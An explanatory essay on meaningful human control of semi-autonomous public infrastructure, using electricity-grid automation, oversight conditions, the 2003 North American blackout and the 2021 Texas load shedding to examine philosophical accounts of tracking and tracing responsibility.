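# Meaningful human control of semi-autonomous public infrastructure

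## How public infrastructure is divided between machines and people

Public infrastructure provides the shared services a society depends on, such as electricity, water, railways, roads and air traffic control. Much of it is semi-autonomous, meaning that machines take some actions unprompted while people supervise them, set their limits or take over. Meaningful human control requires that human reasons shape what these machines do and that a person can fairly be held responsible for the result. People can judge whether a service meets this requirement only if they know which jobs the machines do, which jobs people do, and how much time each job allows.

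The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a human used to do. A factory robot fits that definition, and so does much of the equipment on an electricity grid, but the grid is physically shared. North America has four large grids, or interconnections, and FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2020), a staff guide from the US federal energy regulator, describes each as essentially one large machine. If a big generator in Kentucky fails, the failure affects the whole eastern grid, from Miami to Toronto.

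Customers cannot opt out of this machine. A passenger who distrusts driverless taxis can take an ordinary one. A household that distrusts the grid's automatic controls has nowhere else to go, short of generating its own power, and its water, food supply, heating and communications depend on the same electricity. (European Union law, as Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, summarise it, builds its idea of critical infrastructure on this kind of dependence.)

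Operators cannot safely switch off a power grid when its automation goes wrong. An industrial robot usually has a stop button, and pressing it makes the people nearby safer. Grids store little of the electricity they carry, so generators have to produce it as customers use it, and shutting them all down causes a blackout. This is itself a disaster, as people in Spain and Portugal experienced in April 2025. Restarting the grid then takes "black start" generators, which need no outside power supply. Railways are safer to stop because a stationary train is usually safe, although stopping the whole network strands passengers.

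### The layers of the grid, by speed

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Frequency is the number of cycles alternating current completes per second, nominally 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. It falls when customers draw more power than generators supply and rises when they draw less, so it shows at any moment whether supply matches demand. A protective relay senses a fault and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the affected equipment.

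Relays work fastest. When lightning or a tree causes a short circuit, the relay detects the abnormal current or voltage and the breaker disconnects the line. NERC, which writes North America's grid standards, says in *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) that the equipment must clear the fault soon enough to limit damage and let the system settle again. According to FERC, instability can develop within milliseconds, and engineers count such events in cycles, each a sixtieth of a second long. Many relays then reconnect the line after a preset delay, in case the fault was temporary, and disconnect it for good if the fault is still there.

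A relay can fail to trip when it should, or trip when it should not. The Northeast blackout of 1965 began with an unwanted trip, when a relay disconnected a heavily loaded line near Ontario. Other lines then overloaded and disconnected too, and 30 million people lost power for up to 13 hours. The relay operated as set, but its setting, which dated from before the emergency, was incorrect.

Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Operators can do it by hand, and relays can do it automatically. According to NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), the relays interrupt predefined blocks of demand within seconds or fractions of a second after frequency reaches a set value. Some of those customers have agreed by contract to be interrupted, but last-resort schemes also disconnect customers who have not.

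Automatic frequency control handles most disturbances before they get that far. Large grids lose a generator daily. When this happens, the heavy rotating parts of all the other generators first give up some of their energy, which slows the fall in frequency. Then governors, which regulate a generator's speed much like cruise control in a car, start to feed in more power within milliseconds to seconds. In a NERC example from the western grid, frequency hit its lowest point about ten seconds after the generator failed. No operator takes part in any of this. Governors only stop the fall, so frequency settles somewhere below 60 hertz.

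A slower system, automatic generation control, brings it back over roughly one to ten minutes. A central computer recalculates, at least every six seconds, how far its area is from doing its share. Leaving out small corrections, the formula for this "area control error" is:

ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B, the bias, is the number of megawatts the area should contribute for each tenth of a hertz of deviation, and by convention it is negative. In an example from NERC, an area with a bias of −50 has bought 300 megawatts from its neighbours but is drawing 310, while frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first term is −10. The second adds 5, because the area should be helping to lower a slightly high frequency. The error is therefore −5, which means the area is generating 5 megawatts too little, even though the grid as a whole is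 generating slightly too much. People choose the bias and agree the purchase, while software calculates the error and can then signal generators to make up the difference.

Control-room operators work on a scale of minutes to hours. They watch the same error figure, adjust generation by hand where the software falls short, and keep the grid able to lose its most important single line or generator without the failure spreading. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion. According to FERC, after such a loss operators must bring the system back within normal limits as soon as practical, and within 30 minutes at most, so that it can withstand another failure.

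Operators have room for judgement, which sometimes matters a great deal. On 2 July 1996 a power line in Idaho sagged into a tree and tripped, and a relay wrongly disconnected a parallel line as well. Similar conditions arose the next day, and voltage began to collapse around Boise. This time the collapse was slow enough for the operator to recognise it and disconnect customers to keep the wider system intact.

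Planners have the most time. For the day ahead, they work out which generators should run in each hour, what voltages the network should hold and which failures it must be able to survive. Other planning looks a season, a year or several years ahead. Much of the human judgement in the fast layers comes from settings chosen at this stage. For example, people decide before a frequency collapse which neighbourhoods will lose power during it.

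Railways describe a similar division with grades of automation. In the first grade, a driver drives the train and safety equipment can brake it. In the second, the train runs itself between stations with a driver in the cab. In the third, an attendant is the only staff member aboard. In the fourth, the train can run with no staff aboard.

### Positions in the loop and stages of a task

Engineers and lawyers describe the human role by its position relative to the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Sharma and Pursiainen, researchers in automation and societal safety at the Arctic University of Norway, distinguish four arrangements. The table applies their terms to the layers above, using grid actions as examples.

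| Term | What it means | A grid action |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The system cannot carry out an action until a person approves it | Reconnecting part of the network after an outage, where software proposes the switching and an operator approves it |
| Human on the loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it | Automatic generation control adjusting power plants under a dispatcher's eye |
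| Human out of the loop | The system acts without routine human involvement, inside preset safety limits | A relay disconnecting customers when frequency falls too far |
| Human in command | People set the goals, limits and conditions of use, and the system acts within them | Deciding which customers automatic equipment may cut off, and which it must spare |

The crucial distinction for Sharma and Pursiainen is between a person "in" the loop, who must approve an action, and a person "on" the loop, who can only override it. If the person does nothing, the action is blocked in the first case and goes ahead in the second. They recommend approval for decisions with grave consequences, such as restoring service, and supervision for steady running. They reserve full automation for low-risk work and for jobs where people are physically too slow. They argue that infrastructure needs all of these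 arrangements, sometimes at once, and must be able to switch between them. Their scheme is conceptual, drawn from earlier literature and technical standards, and they do not test it on operating data.

Their treatment of "in command" seems too narrow. They apply the term mainly to crises and other strategic situations that involve political and ethical trade-offs. But people who fix a relay's threshold months in advance are also setting limits within which a machine will act. They can be out of the loop at the instant the relay trips and still be in command of it, because they chose all its settings. Much of the dispute about fast automation is over which of these two facts matters more for control.

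The loop terms also don't specify how much of a task the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions that designers can automate separately and to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automatic generation control covers all four. It collects measurements every few seconds, computes the error, selects a correction and sends the signal. A demand forecast covers the first two and leaves the choice of power plants to a person. Calling both "automation" causes a good deal of confusion, particularly about AI.

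Parasuraman and colleagues wanted a basis for deciding what to automate, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Researchers disagree about how well such models predict those changes. In a reply to comments by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Forecasts of operator performance therefore call for caution, but the four functions remain useful for the simpler task of describing what a given machine does.

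### What learned systems do in late 2026

The automatic equipment described so far can run on fixed rules. Engineers set a threshold or formula, and anyone who knows it can work out what the device should do. A learned system, which is what people now usually mean by AI, learns its behaviour from data, and nobody has specified its response to each situation in advance. In the named deployments that grid operators and regulators have described, such systems mostly forecast, inspect, sort documents and advise.

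PJM runs the high-voltage grid across a large part of the eastern United States. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), describes HyperQ, a tool PJM deployed with Google's Tapestry project to review applications to connect new power plants. HyperQ checks, for instance, whether applicants have shown that they control the site, and flags possible deficiencies for staff. Khan also lists outage planning, forecasting, transformer health and operator training as possible uses of AI tools, but does not say that PJM relies on them for this work. He adds, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid."

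Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to disclose every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The commission's definition of AI includes predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, so the inventories should cover advice as well as direct control. Some uses were already public. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data for managing vegetation near its lines, and National Grid has deployed the GridCARE system to help free up connection capacity for large customers. Consolidated Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI in customer service, inspection and mapping, and to spot equipment problems early.

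None of these tools opens a breaker. All are American and nearly all come from the electricity sector, so they don't show how work is divided between machines and people in railways, water, roads or air traffic control, or in other countries' grids.

Some research projects would bring AI closer to the control room. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is working with Amazon Web Services on AI that would help operators during storms, wildfires and attacks, according to a laboratory release in AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The project is meant to test claims about what Amazon's tools could do, which are still unproven. The test site is a control-room simulator, according to an earlier release in AZoM's *PNNL Launches AI Initiative to Strengthen National Power Grid Security*. The US Energy Department is also funding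 AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, as Larson reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). In Texas, however, the grid operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new connections, according to Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026).

In the electric grid, learned systems that act directly are easiest to find in customers' buildings. RAND, the US research institute, describes two applications that are starting to be used. One adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. The other shifts demand to cheaper hours, for instance by delaying a washing machine until evening. RAND also reports that grid operators have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. It does not name the operators or say whether a person approves the isolation, so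 it is unclear whether these systems act or only advise.

In a German project, the utility Stadtwerk am See and several research institutes developed prototype AI controllers for low-voltage networks. The controllers would prevent congestion by flattening peaks and, if necessary, cutting back generation. NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability* reports that the partners used data from an industrial estate and simulated the control. One obstacle was a lack of measurements, which a learned controller needs, because network operators in many parts of Germany often know very little about the state of individual lines.

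Estimates of what such systems would achieve also come from models. RAND's researchers modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI control of building heating more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. Shifting demand improved reserves but barely changed prices, and automatic control of wind-farm turbines saved almost nothing. In a separate working paper, they ran thousands of simulations of a grid while increasing the number of operators with AI, and performance began to decline once the share of those operators passed a certain point. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, which operators without it struggled to understand and respond to. No utility has reported this effect, but the mechanism is plausible because operators share a grid, so one that never adopts AI is still affected by the choices of a neighbour that does.

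## Why having a person in the loop is not the same as control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human involvement after launch. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in a 2013 report on the United Kingdom's policy on such weapons. The phrase became a major theme at a United Nations meeting in Geneva the following year (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*). *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) explains that many governments liked the phrase because, unlike a ban, it left room for some autonomy.

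The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) then extended the idea to a civilian technology, self-driving cars, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduce covers automated transport, decision-support software and care robots as well as weapons. Electricity and water are not among its main fields, so the idea needs some adaptation to apply to them.

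### What "meaningful" excludes

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for UN delegates, bases the requirement for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that it is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second, which is the reason for the word "meaningful", is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense.

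Horowitz and Scharre give a starker version of the case, in which a person sits in a room and must press a button every time a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person is in the loop in the strict sense, since nothing fires without the button press. But the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences, and Horowitz and Scharre call this control "far from meaningful".

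A person can control a weapon even when machines stand between the person and the target. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers, may have only seconds to decide, and leaves the steering of the missile to another computer. Horowitz and Scharre still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether to fire. Control does not require a button press for every shot either. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles without approval for each one. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch them on and watching them run, much as grid planners control a relay by choosing its settings.

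An operator in an electricity control room could easily end up approving actions without being able to judge them. For example, software might propose the switching steps to restore power after an outage and require an operator to approve each one. If the screen shows only the proposal and an "approve" button, or if proposals arrive faster than anyone can check them, the operator has no more control than someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

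### The argument in four steps

The general argument runs as follows:

1. To control a process, a person must have causal power, meaning that they can change what happens.
2. They also need information, time, competence and authority.
3. A person can be present, and can even have to approve every action, while lacking any of these.
4. So presence is not enough for control.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The need for causal power is hard to dispute. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work, from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. Cutting off part of a city's electricity is a real but unattractive option.

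To control a machine, a person who can stop it must also know when to do so. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person who throws switches blindly may prevent a disaster by luck, but cannot do so reliably. Neither can a person who knows what is wrong but has no time to act, or no idea how. Authority is the least obvious requirement, since an operator may be physically able to open a breaker without permission, but people who expect trouble for intervening often won't. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even having to file a report after each override could lead people to leave bad outputs alone.

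All of these requirements come in degrees. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of campaigning experts, once demanded that commanders have "full" awareness of the target area and a means of calling off an attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that people have used weapons without such awareness since at least the catapult, and they prefer Article 36's standard of "adequate" information. That standard also makes sense for a control room, where no operator knows the condition of every line. A person's presence doesn't guarantee control, but this argument doesn't settle how much information or time is enough.

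### The conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The grid examples in the table are illustrations.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The command to open a breaker never reaches it |
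| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, the available actions and their effects | The alarm screen has frozen |
| Self-control | The person can decide on any available action and follow through | An exhausted operator cannot stay attentive on a night shift |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | A manager cares more about avoiding the cost of a shutdown |

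Epistemic access corresponds to information in the argument above. Time has no separate row because Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as undermining the other conditions. A person with a few seconds' warning may not have enough knowledge, and a person who can override the system only for a split second may not have causal power. Sterz and colleagues mention authority in their definition of oversight, as something overseers typically have.

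Competence is deliberately left out as a separate condition. A competent person is roughly one who knows what to do and can do it, so competence matters by helping people meet the other conditions. This makes the definition tidy, but for infrastructure it seems better to keep competence separate, because training operators and improving displays fix different problems.

The four conditions also cover attention and motive, which the argument's list leaves out. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. This person could have all the power and information they need and still be useless as a safeguard. Motive is harder to engineer than attention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study that applies the four conditions, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people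 with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions in the table are also the conditions for moral responsibility. This connects the two halves of meaningful human control, because an overseer without power, knowledge or self-control is badly placed to prevent a harm and cannot fairly be blamed for it. Some evidence suggests that people see their own position this way. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one. But these are perceptions, and people can be wrong about what they are responsible for.

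### Oversight, veto and accountability

Human oversight is a role in which a person supervises a system, usually with the authority to intervene. An organisation can assign someone this role without giving them the means to perform it, so oversight can exist without control.

A veto lets a person block an action that the machine proposes or is already taking. It can prevent harm from those actions but not from inaction, because a person who has only a veto cannot order a step that no machine has proposed. Grid emergencies often require such a step, for example disconnecting customers before an overload spreads.

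Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. It applies after the event, and an organisation can impose it on anyone, including people who could not have changed the outcome. Article 36 listed it as a requirement in addition to information and positive human action, not as a substitute for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible when they lacked the relevant knowledge, capacity and opportunity may be unfair and difficult to enforce in court.

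### How small weaknesses multiply

A simple model makes the argument quantitative. For a supervisor to prevent a harm, four things have to happen in order, so the chance of success is a product:

P(harm prevented) = P(notices) × P(diagnoses in time, having noticed) × P(can act, having diagnosed) × P(action works, having acted)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the steps before it. "In time" depends on the time margin, which is the time before the harm becomes irreversible minus the time the person needs to respond. Chin and colleagues similarly describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles.

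As an illustration, suppose each of the four steps succeeds with probability 0.9. All four then succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so a supervisor who is good at every step still fails to prevent about one harm in three. To reach 0.9 overall, each step would have to succeed about 97.4 percent of the time.

The overall chance of success also can't be higher than the chance of the weakest step. If a supervisor has a 10 percent chance of noticing a problem and does everything else perfectly, the overall chance is 10 percent, and more authority or a better stop button will not raise it. Adding a second supervisor would raise a 66 percent overall chance to about 88 percent if both have the same odds, but only if the two fail independently. If both rely on the same alarm and it breaks, the second person adds little.

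The model leaves out the harm that supervisors do by intervening when they shouldn't. Sterz and colleagues note that people sometimes override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. An operator who disconnected a suburb at every flicker would score well on this formula while endangering the public with needless outages.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

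In August 2003 a power failure spread from northern Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the official investigation, traces the start of the failure to the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The automation consisted of conventional alarm software and protective relays, none of which used machine learning.

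Shortly after 14:14, the alarm and logging system in FirstEnergy's control room failed, and it stayed down until after the blackout. At 15:05 an important high-voltage line, Harding-Chamberlin, hit an overgrown tree and tripped. The operators did not know they had lost it. The grid had been secure until then. When investigators simulated more than 800 possible failures as of 15:05, none pushed a line or a voltage past its limit. After the line tripped, the system no longer met the N-1 criterion, and more lines began to fail.

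FirstEnergy, its neighbours and MISO, the regional coordinator, began to realise the danger only at around 15:46, about 90 minutes after the alarms failed and 41 minutes after the first line tripped. The Task Force concluded that by then the only step that might have averted the blackout was to disconnect at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, roughly an eighth of what FirstEnergy had been supplying at 15:00. Nobody did this, and at 16:06 the Sammis-Star line failed. The cascade became uncontrollable as relays tripped lines and generators. It spread from the Akron area across much of the region within seven minutes and brought down 263 power plants, according to interim findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

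The effect of load shedding would have depended on its timing. Silverstein, one of the investigators, said the failure would have remained "a local Ohio problem" if FirstEnergy had disconnected the 1,500 megawatts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The Task Force is more cautious, saying that by 15:46 it may already have been too late. If both are right, the operators needed to act earlier, and so needed to know about the problem earlier.

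The operators had the authority to act, and NERC's 30-minute limit required them to use it. They also had an hour between the first line failure and the final cascade. But the limit applied only once they had found the problem. If they had known about it at 15:05, their deadline would have been 15:35, and nobody began to understand what was happening until 15:46. In the model's terms, the chance of noticing had fallen so low that the later steps hardly mattered. An alarm system that has stopped working looks the same to operators as one with nothing to report, and trusting the lack of alarms over other evidence is a form of automation bias.

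FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise the emergency even after other organisations telephoned with signs of trouble. The Task Force found them inadequately trained and prepared for emergencies, so they lacked competence as well as information. It is also unclear how quickly they could have disconnected so many customers by hand. The investigators could not find any FirstEnergy plan even for the sudden loss of the Perry nuclear plant, the most critical single failure the area faced.

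A second set of supervisors, at MISO, was nearly blind as well. At about 12:15, the software that estimated the state of their grid produced a bad result. An analyst turned off the setting that ran it automatically every five minutes while he fixed the problem, then forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but the software then lacked the correct status of another failed line and did not fully work again until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

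The blackout was not entirely beyond human control. FirstEnergy's planning study for that summer had focused on single failures, and assumed that every transmission line would be in service and only one large power plant would be out. In May 2003 a neighbouring utility, AEP, had shown the company studies in which nine different pairs of failures would probably lead to voltage collapse across north-east Ohio. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, and blames the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. This is compatible with the operators on shift having lacked control because, as Chin and colleagues point out, control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Managers and planners could have arranged better training, tree trimming and sounder studies long before that afternoon.

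The lesson also applies to learned systems because it concerns what the supervisor can see and understand, whatever the software. If anything, AI makes the problem harder. Abbink and colleagues note that even designers have difficulty fully understanding many AI systems, so an operator whose screen works perfectly may still not know why a system did what it did.

### Is the phrase too vague to be useful?

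The button-presser and the Ohio operators are clear cases, but critics complain that the phrase "meaningful human control" gives no guidance on others. Horowitz and Scharre themselves warned that without a definition it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. A decade later, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still find no universally accepted definition and no place for the concept in existing humanitarian law. They also report that the United States criticises it as subjective and ambiguous. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on the same debate, goes further and rejects a call for meaningful human control as the answer. It treats the dispute as one about which roles to give people and which to give machines.

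In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the vagueness of "meaningful human control" was useful. This "constructive ambiguity", as they call it, let governments that disagreed about autonomous weapons discuss human control without first giving up their positions. It also let them set aside an intractable dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins, and ask what kinds of control people ought to have.

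This is a good defence of the phrase as a way to start negotiations, but a weaker defence of it as a rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this. They say that international consensus does not extend to the content of the requirement, and they spend the rest of their article proposing some. They want people to be able to act as a fail-safe, to answer for what happens and to make the moral decisions. Strict human control would be the default, with exceptions only where states agree on them for particular weapons.

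Sterz and colleagues defend vagueness on different grounds. They argue that words like "sufficient" in their definitions are deliberately open because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different amounts of power and knowledge. This argument suits infrastructure better, since a utility has no treaty to negotiate and its engineers can specify the amounts. The N-1 criterion and the 30-minute limit show that engineers can be precise about how secure a grid must be. In 2003 FirstEnergy needed equally precise requirements for how soon its operators must learn that their alarms had failed and how quickly they must be able to disconnect 1,500 megawatts.

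## Tracking and tracing: a philosophical account of control and its critics

The conditions for effective oversight describe a person supervising a machine. Much of the equipment on a grid acts before any supervisor could, so it needs a test that doesn't require one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a test that covers the whole arrangement of machines and people, including those who designed the machines and wrote the rules. The arrangement must respond to human reasons, which they call tracking, and someone in it must understand what it does and be able to answer for it, which they call tracing. They derive both requirements from a theory about how people control their own actions.

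### Guidance control

Philosophers have long disputed whether people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes in their brains, upbringing and circumstances. Compatibilists say they can, while incompatibilists say this would require some special power to escape those causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism because it bases responsibility on how the process behind a decision works, and that process can include machines. If responsibility depended on a special human power instead, handing a decision to a machine might end human responsibility for the result.

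The theory they choose comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who published it in 1998. In this theory, people have "guidance control" over an action when the process that led to it meets two conditions.

First, the process must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons to act, or to hold back, and to behave accordingly. An agoraphobic who stays indoors while someone in the street needs help fails this condition. She sees that she ought to go out, but her phobia stops her from acting on that reason.

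The process must also be the person's own, which means she has taken responsibility for it by recognizing that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. A brainwashed person doesn't meet this condition, however sensibly she reasons. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin does, because she knowingly chose a random method and can't shift responsibility for the result to the coin.

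Fischer and Ravizza mainly considered processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to tools, following philosophers who argue that human thinking extends beyond the brain. A relay, its settings and the engineer who chose them can then count as a single decision process. One can ask whether that process responds to reasons, and whose process it is.

### Tracking

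To make "responsive to reasons" precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal in the Wimbledon final, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. He has won, but rain had interrupted play and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer's belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because she would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore also requires that the person would not believe the claim if it were false and would believe it if it were true. A belief that meets both conditions follows the facts as a thermometer reading follows the temperature.

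Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to what a system does. For an action A and a relevant reason R in its favour, and leaving aside reasons that point the other way, tracking requires that:

1. If R held, the system would do A.
2. If R did not hold, the system would not do A.

Let R be a shortage of power severe enough to bring down the grid, and let A be disconnecting customers. A relay that trips when the grid's frequency falls to a well-chosen threshold satisfies both conditionals as long as its readings are accurate. If a faulty sensor would make it trip when there is no such shortage, it fails the second conditional, even if this has never happened. A record free of false trips is therefore not enough to establish tracking.

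The system has to represent the relevant facts accurately enough for the task, and it has to respond to the values, purposes and changing instructions of the people responsible. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis-management technology, calls the first requirement world-tracking and the second reason-tracking.

A learned system can fail at world-tracking while appearing to work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and classified new pictures correctly. It relied on the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. They don't exclude machine learning for this reason, and accept that people must set a reasonable threshold for how reliable a system has to be. But they also require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably"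 responsive, which rules out a system that is right only by luck.

Their definition requires a system to track human reasons but leaves open whose. A system can be under meaningful human control without following its operator's reasons in every situation, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others, such as designers, programmers or legislators. A self-driving car, for example, should obey a public authority's traffic rules and can ignore a driver's eccentric reading of them. The theory's most important consequence for infrastructure is that nobody has to approve an action as it happens. A relay that acts in a fraction of a second can be under control if it responds to the reasons its planners and regulators had for installing it.

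People can also improve tracking by simplifying the machine's surroundings. A vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if road designers give it a separate lane. Railways do something similar when they fence their tracks.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present meaningful human control as necessary for a good system, but insist that it is not sufficient. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon does what she wants, in line with her reasons, so it is under meaningful human control, and she is guilty of an unlawful attack. Similarly, a power grid would be fully under human control if a government set its relays to black out opposition districts first.

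### Tracing

Tracing adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be the person's own. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash. He is still responsible, because his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would drive.

With automated systems, someone else often made the earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

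A single person must meet both conditions. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Although everyone means well, nobody satisfies the tracing condition, which leaves a responsibility gap.

Aircraft collision avoidance shows how a duty can move to an earlier time. The normal policy in a split-second emergency is for the pilot to defer to the system, so the pilot's responsibility includes checking beforehand, or having others check, that the system will make it possible to avoid a collision. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. If the pilot did everything right and an engineer did not, the accident traces to the engineer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is meant to ensure that someone is always able and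 motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to identify who is to blame afterwards.

### Load shedding in Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, severe cold disabled power stations across Texas and nearby states. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official investigation by FERC and NERC, found that 1,045 generating units failed, lost output or did not start. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation unavailable for more than two days, nearly half of the highest winter demand it had ever recorded.

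The worst moment came on 15 February, when frequency fell and recovered between about midnight and 2 a.m. According to ERCOT, it stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes at that level, protective equipment could have started to disconnect more generators, and the whole Texas grid might have collapsed. Operators stopped the fall by ordering utilities to disconnect customers.

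ERCOT ordered a total of 20,000 megawatts of rolling blackouts during the crisis, according to American City and County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. Including cuts in neighbouring grids, the total was 23,418 megawatts, which FERC and NERC call the largest controlled load shedding in US history. Rolling blackouts are supposed to move from one area to the next, but the utilities struggled to rotate them without using circuits reserved for automatic load shedding. The power cuts affected over 4.5 million Texans and lasted up to four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

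People ordered these cuts, and conventional equipment carried them out. By the two conditionals above, the scheme did well at its main task, because it disconnected customers when there was a dangerous shortage of power.

But the load shedding also disconnected natural gas facilities that supplied fuel to power stations, because nobody had identified those facilities as critical. A power station that runs short of gas produces less electricity, which can force further cuts. The gas shortage began before the load shedding, as production at the wells had started to decline the week before, but the load shedding made it worse and so worked against its own purpose.

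Some customers were helping to keep the generators running, which was a reason not to disconnect them. Tracking this reason required the utility to leave a circuit connected if it fed a gas facility that power stations relied on. The scheme failed to track it because, for many such facilities, the utility would not have done so.

Human approval in real time didn't help. The operators who gave the orders were responding to frequency and megawatts, and they couldn't tell from those numbers which circuits fed gas facilities. A fully automatic relay with a correct list of circuits would have tracked this reason better than the operators did.

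The decision to shed load is easy to trace to ERCOT's operators, who knew the consequences of waiting and were responsible for acting. The choice of circuits is much harder to trace. Gas companies were best placed to know which power stations they supplied, while utilities knew which circuits they would cut in an emergency. Unless someone had combined this knowledge, each group had only half of what tracing requires, as in the case of the programmers and the commanders.

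One can reply that tracing only requires a person to be "in a position to understand". A cold spell in 2011 had also forced operators to shed load and disrupted gas facilities, and federal investigators published recommendations that August. The managers and regulators who prepared emergency plans over the following decade could have found out which gas facilities the cuts would hit, so responsibility for the choice of circuits seems to trace to them. This reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on what "in a position to" means. Responsibility gaps will be rare if the phrase covers anyone who could have found out by asking, but Texas probably had one if it covers only people who had the relevant facts at hand.

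### Whose reasons should the system track?

Critics have focused most on the question the definition leaves open. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed arranging reasons on a scale of proximity, and *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) uses that scale to organise a general framework. Proximal reasons are close to the action, such as an operator's intention to cut 500 megawatts in the next few minutes. Distal reasons are further from it and more general, such as society's interest in keeping the grid running and homes warm.

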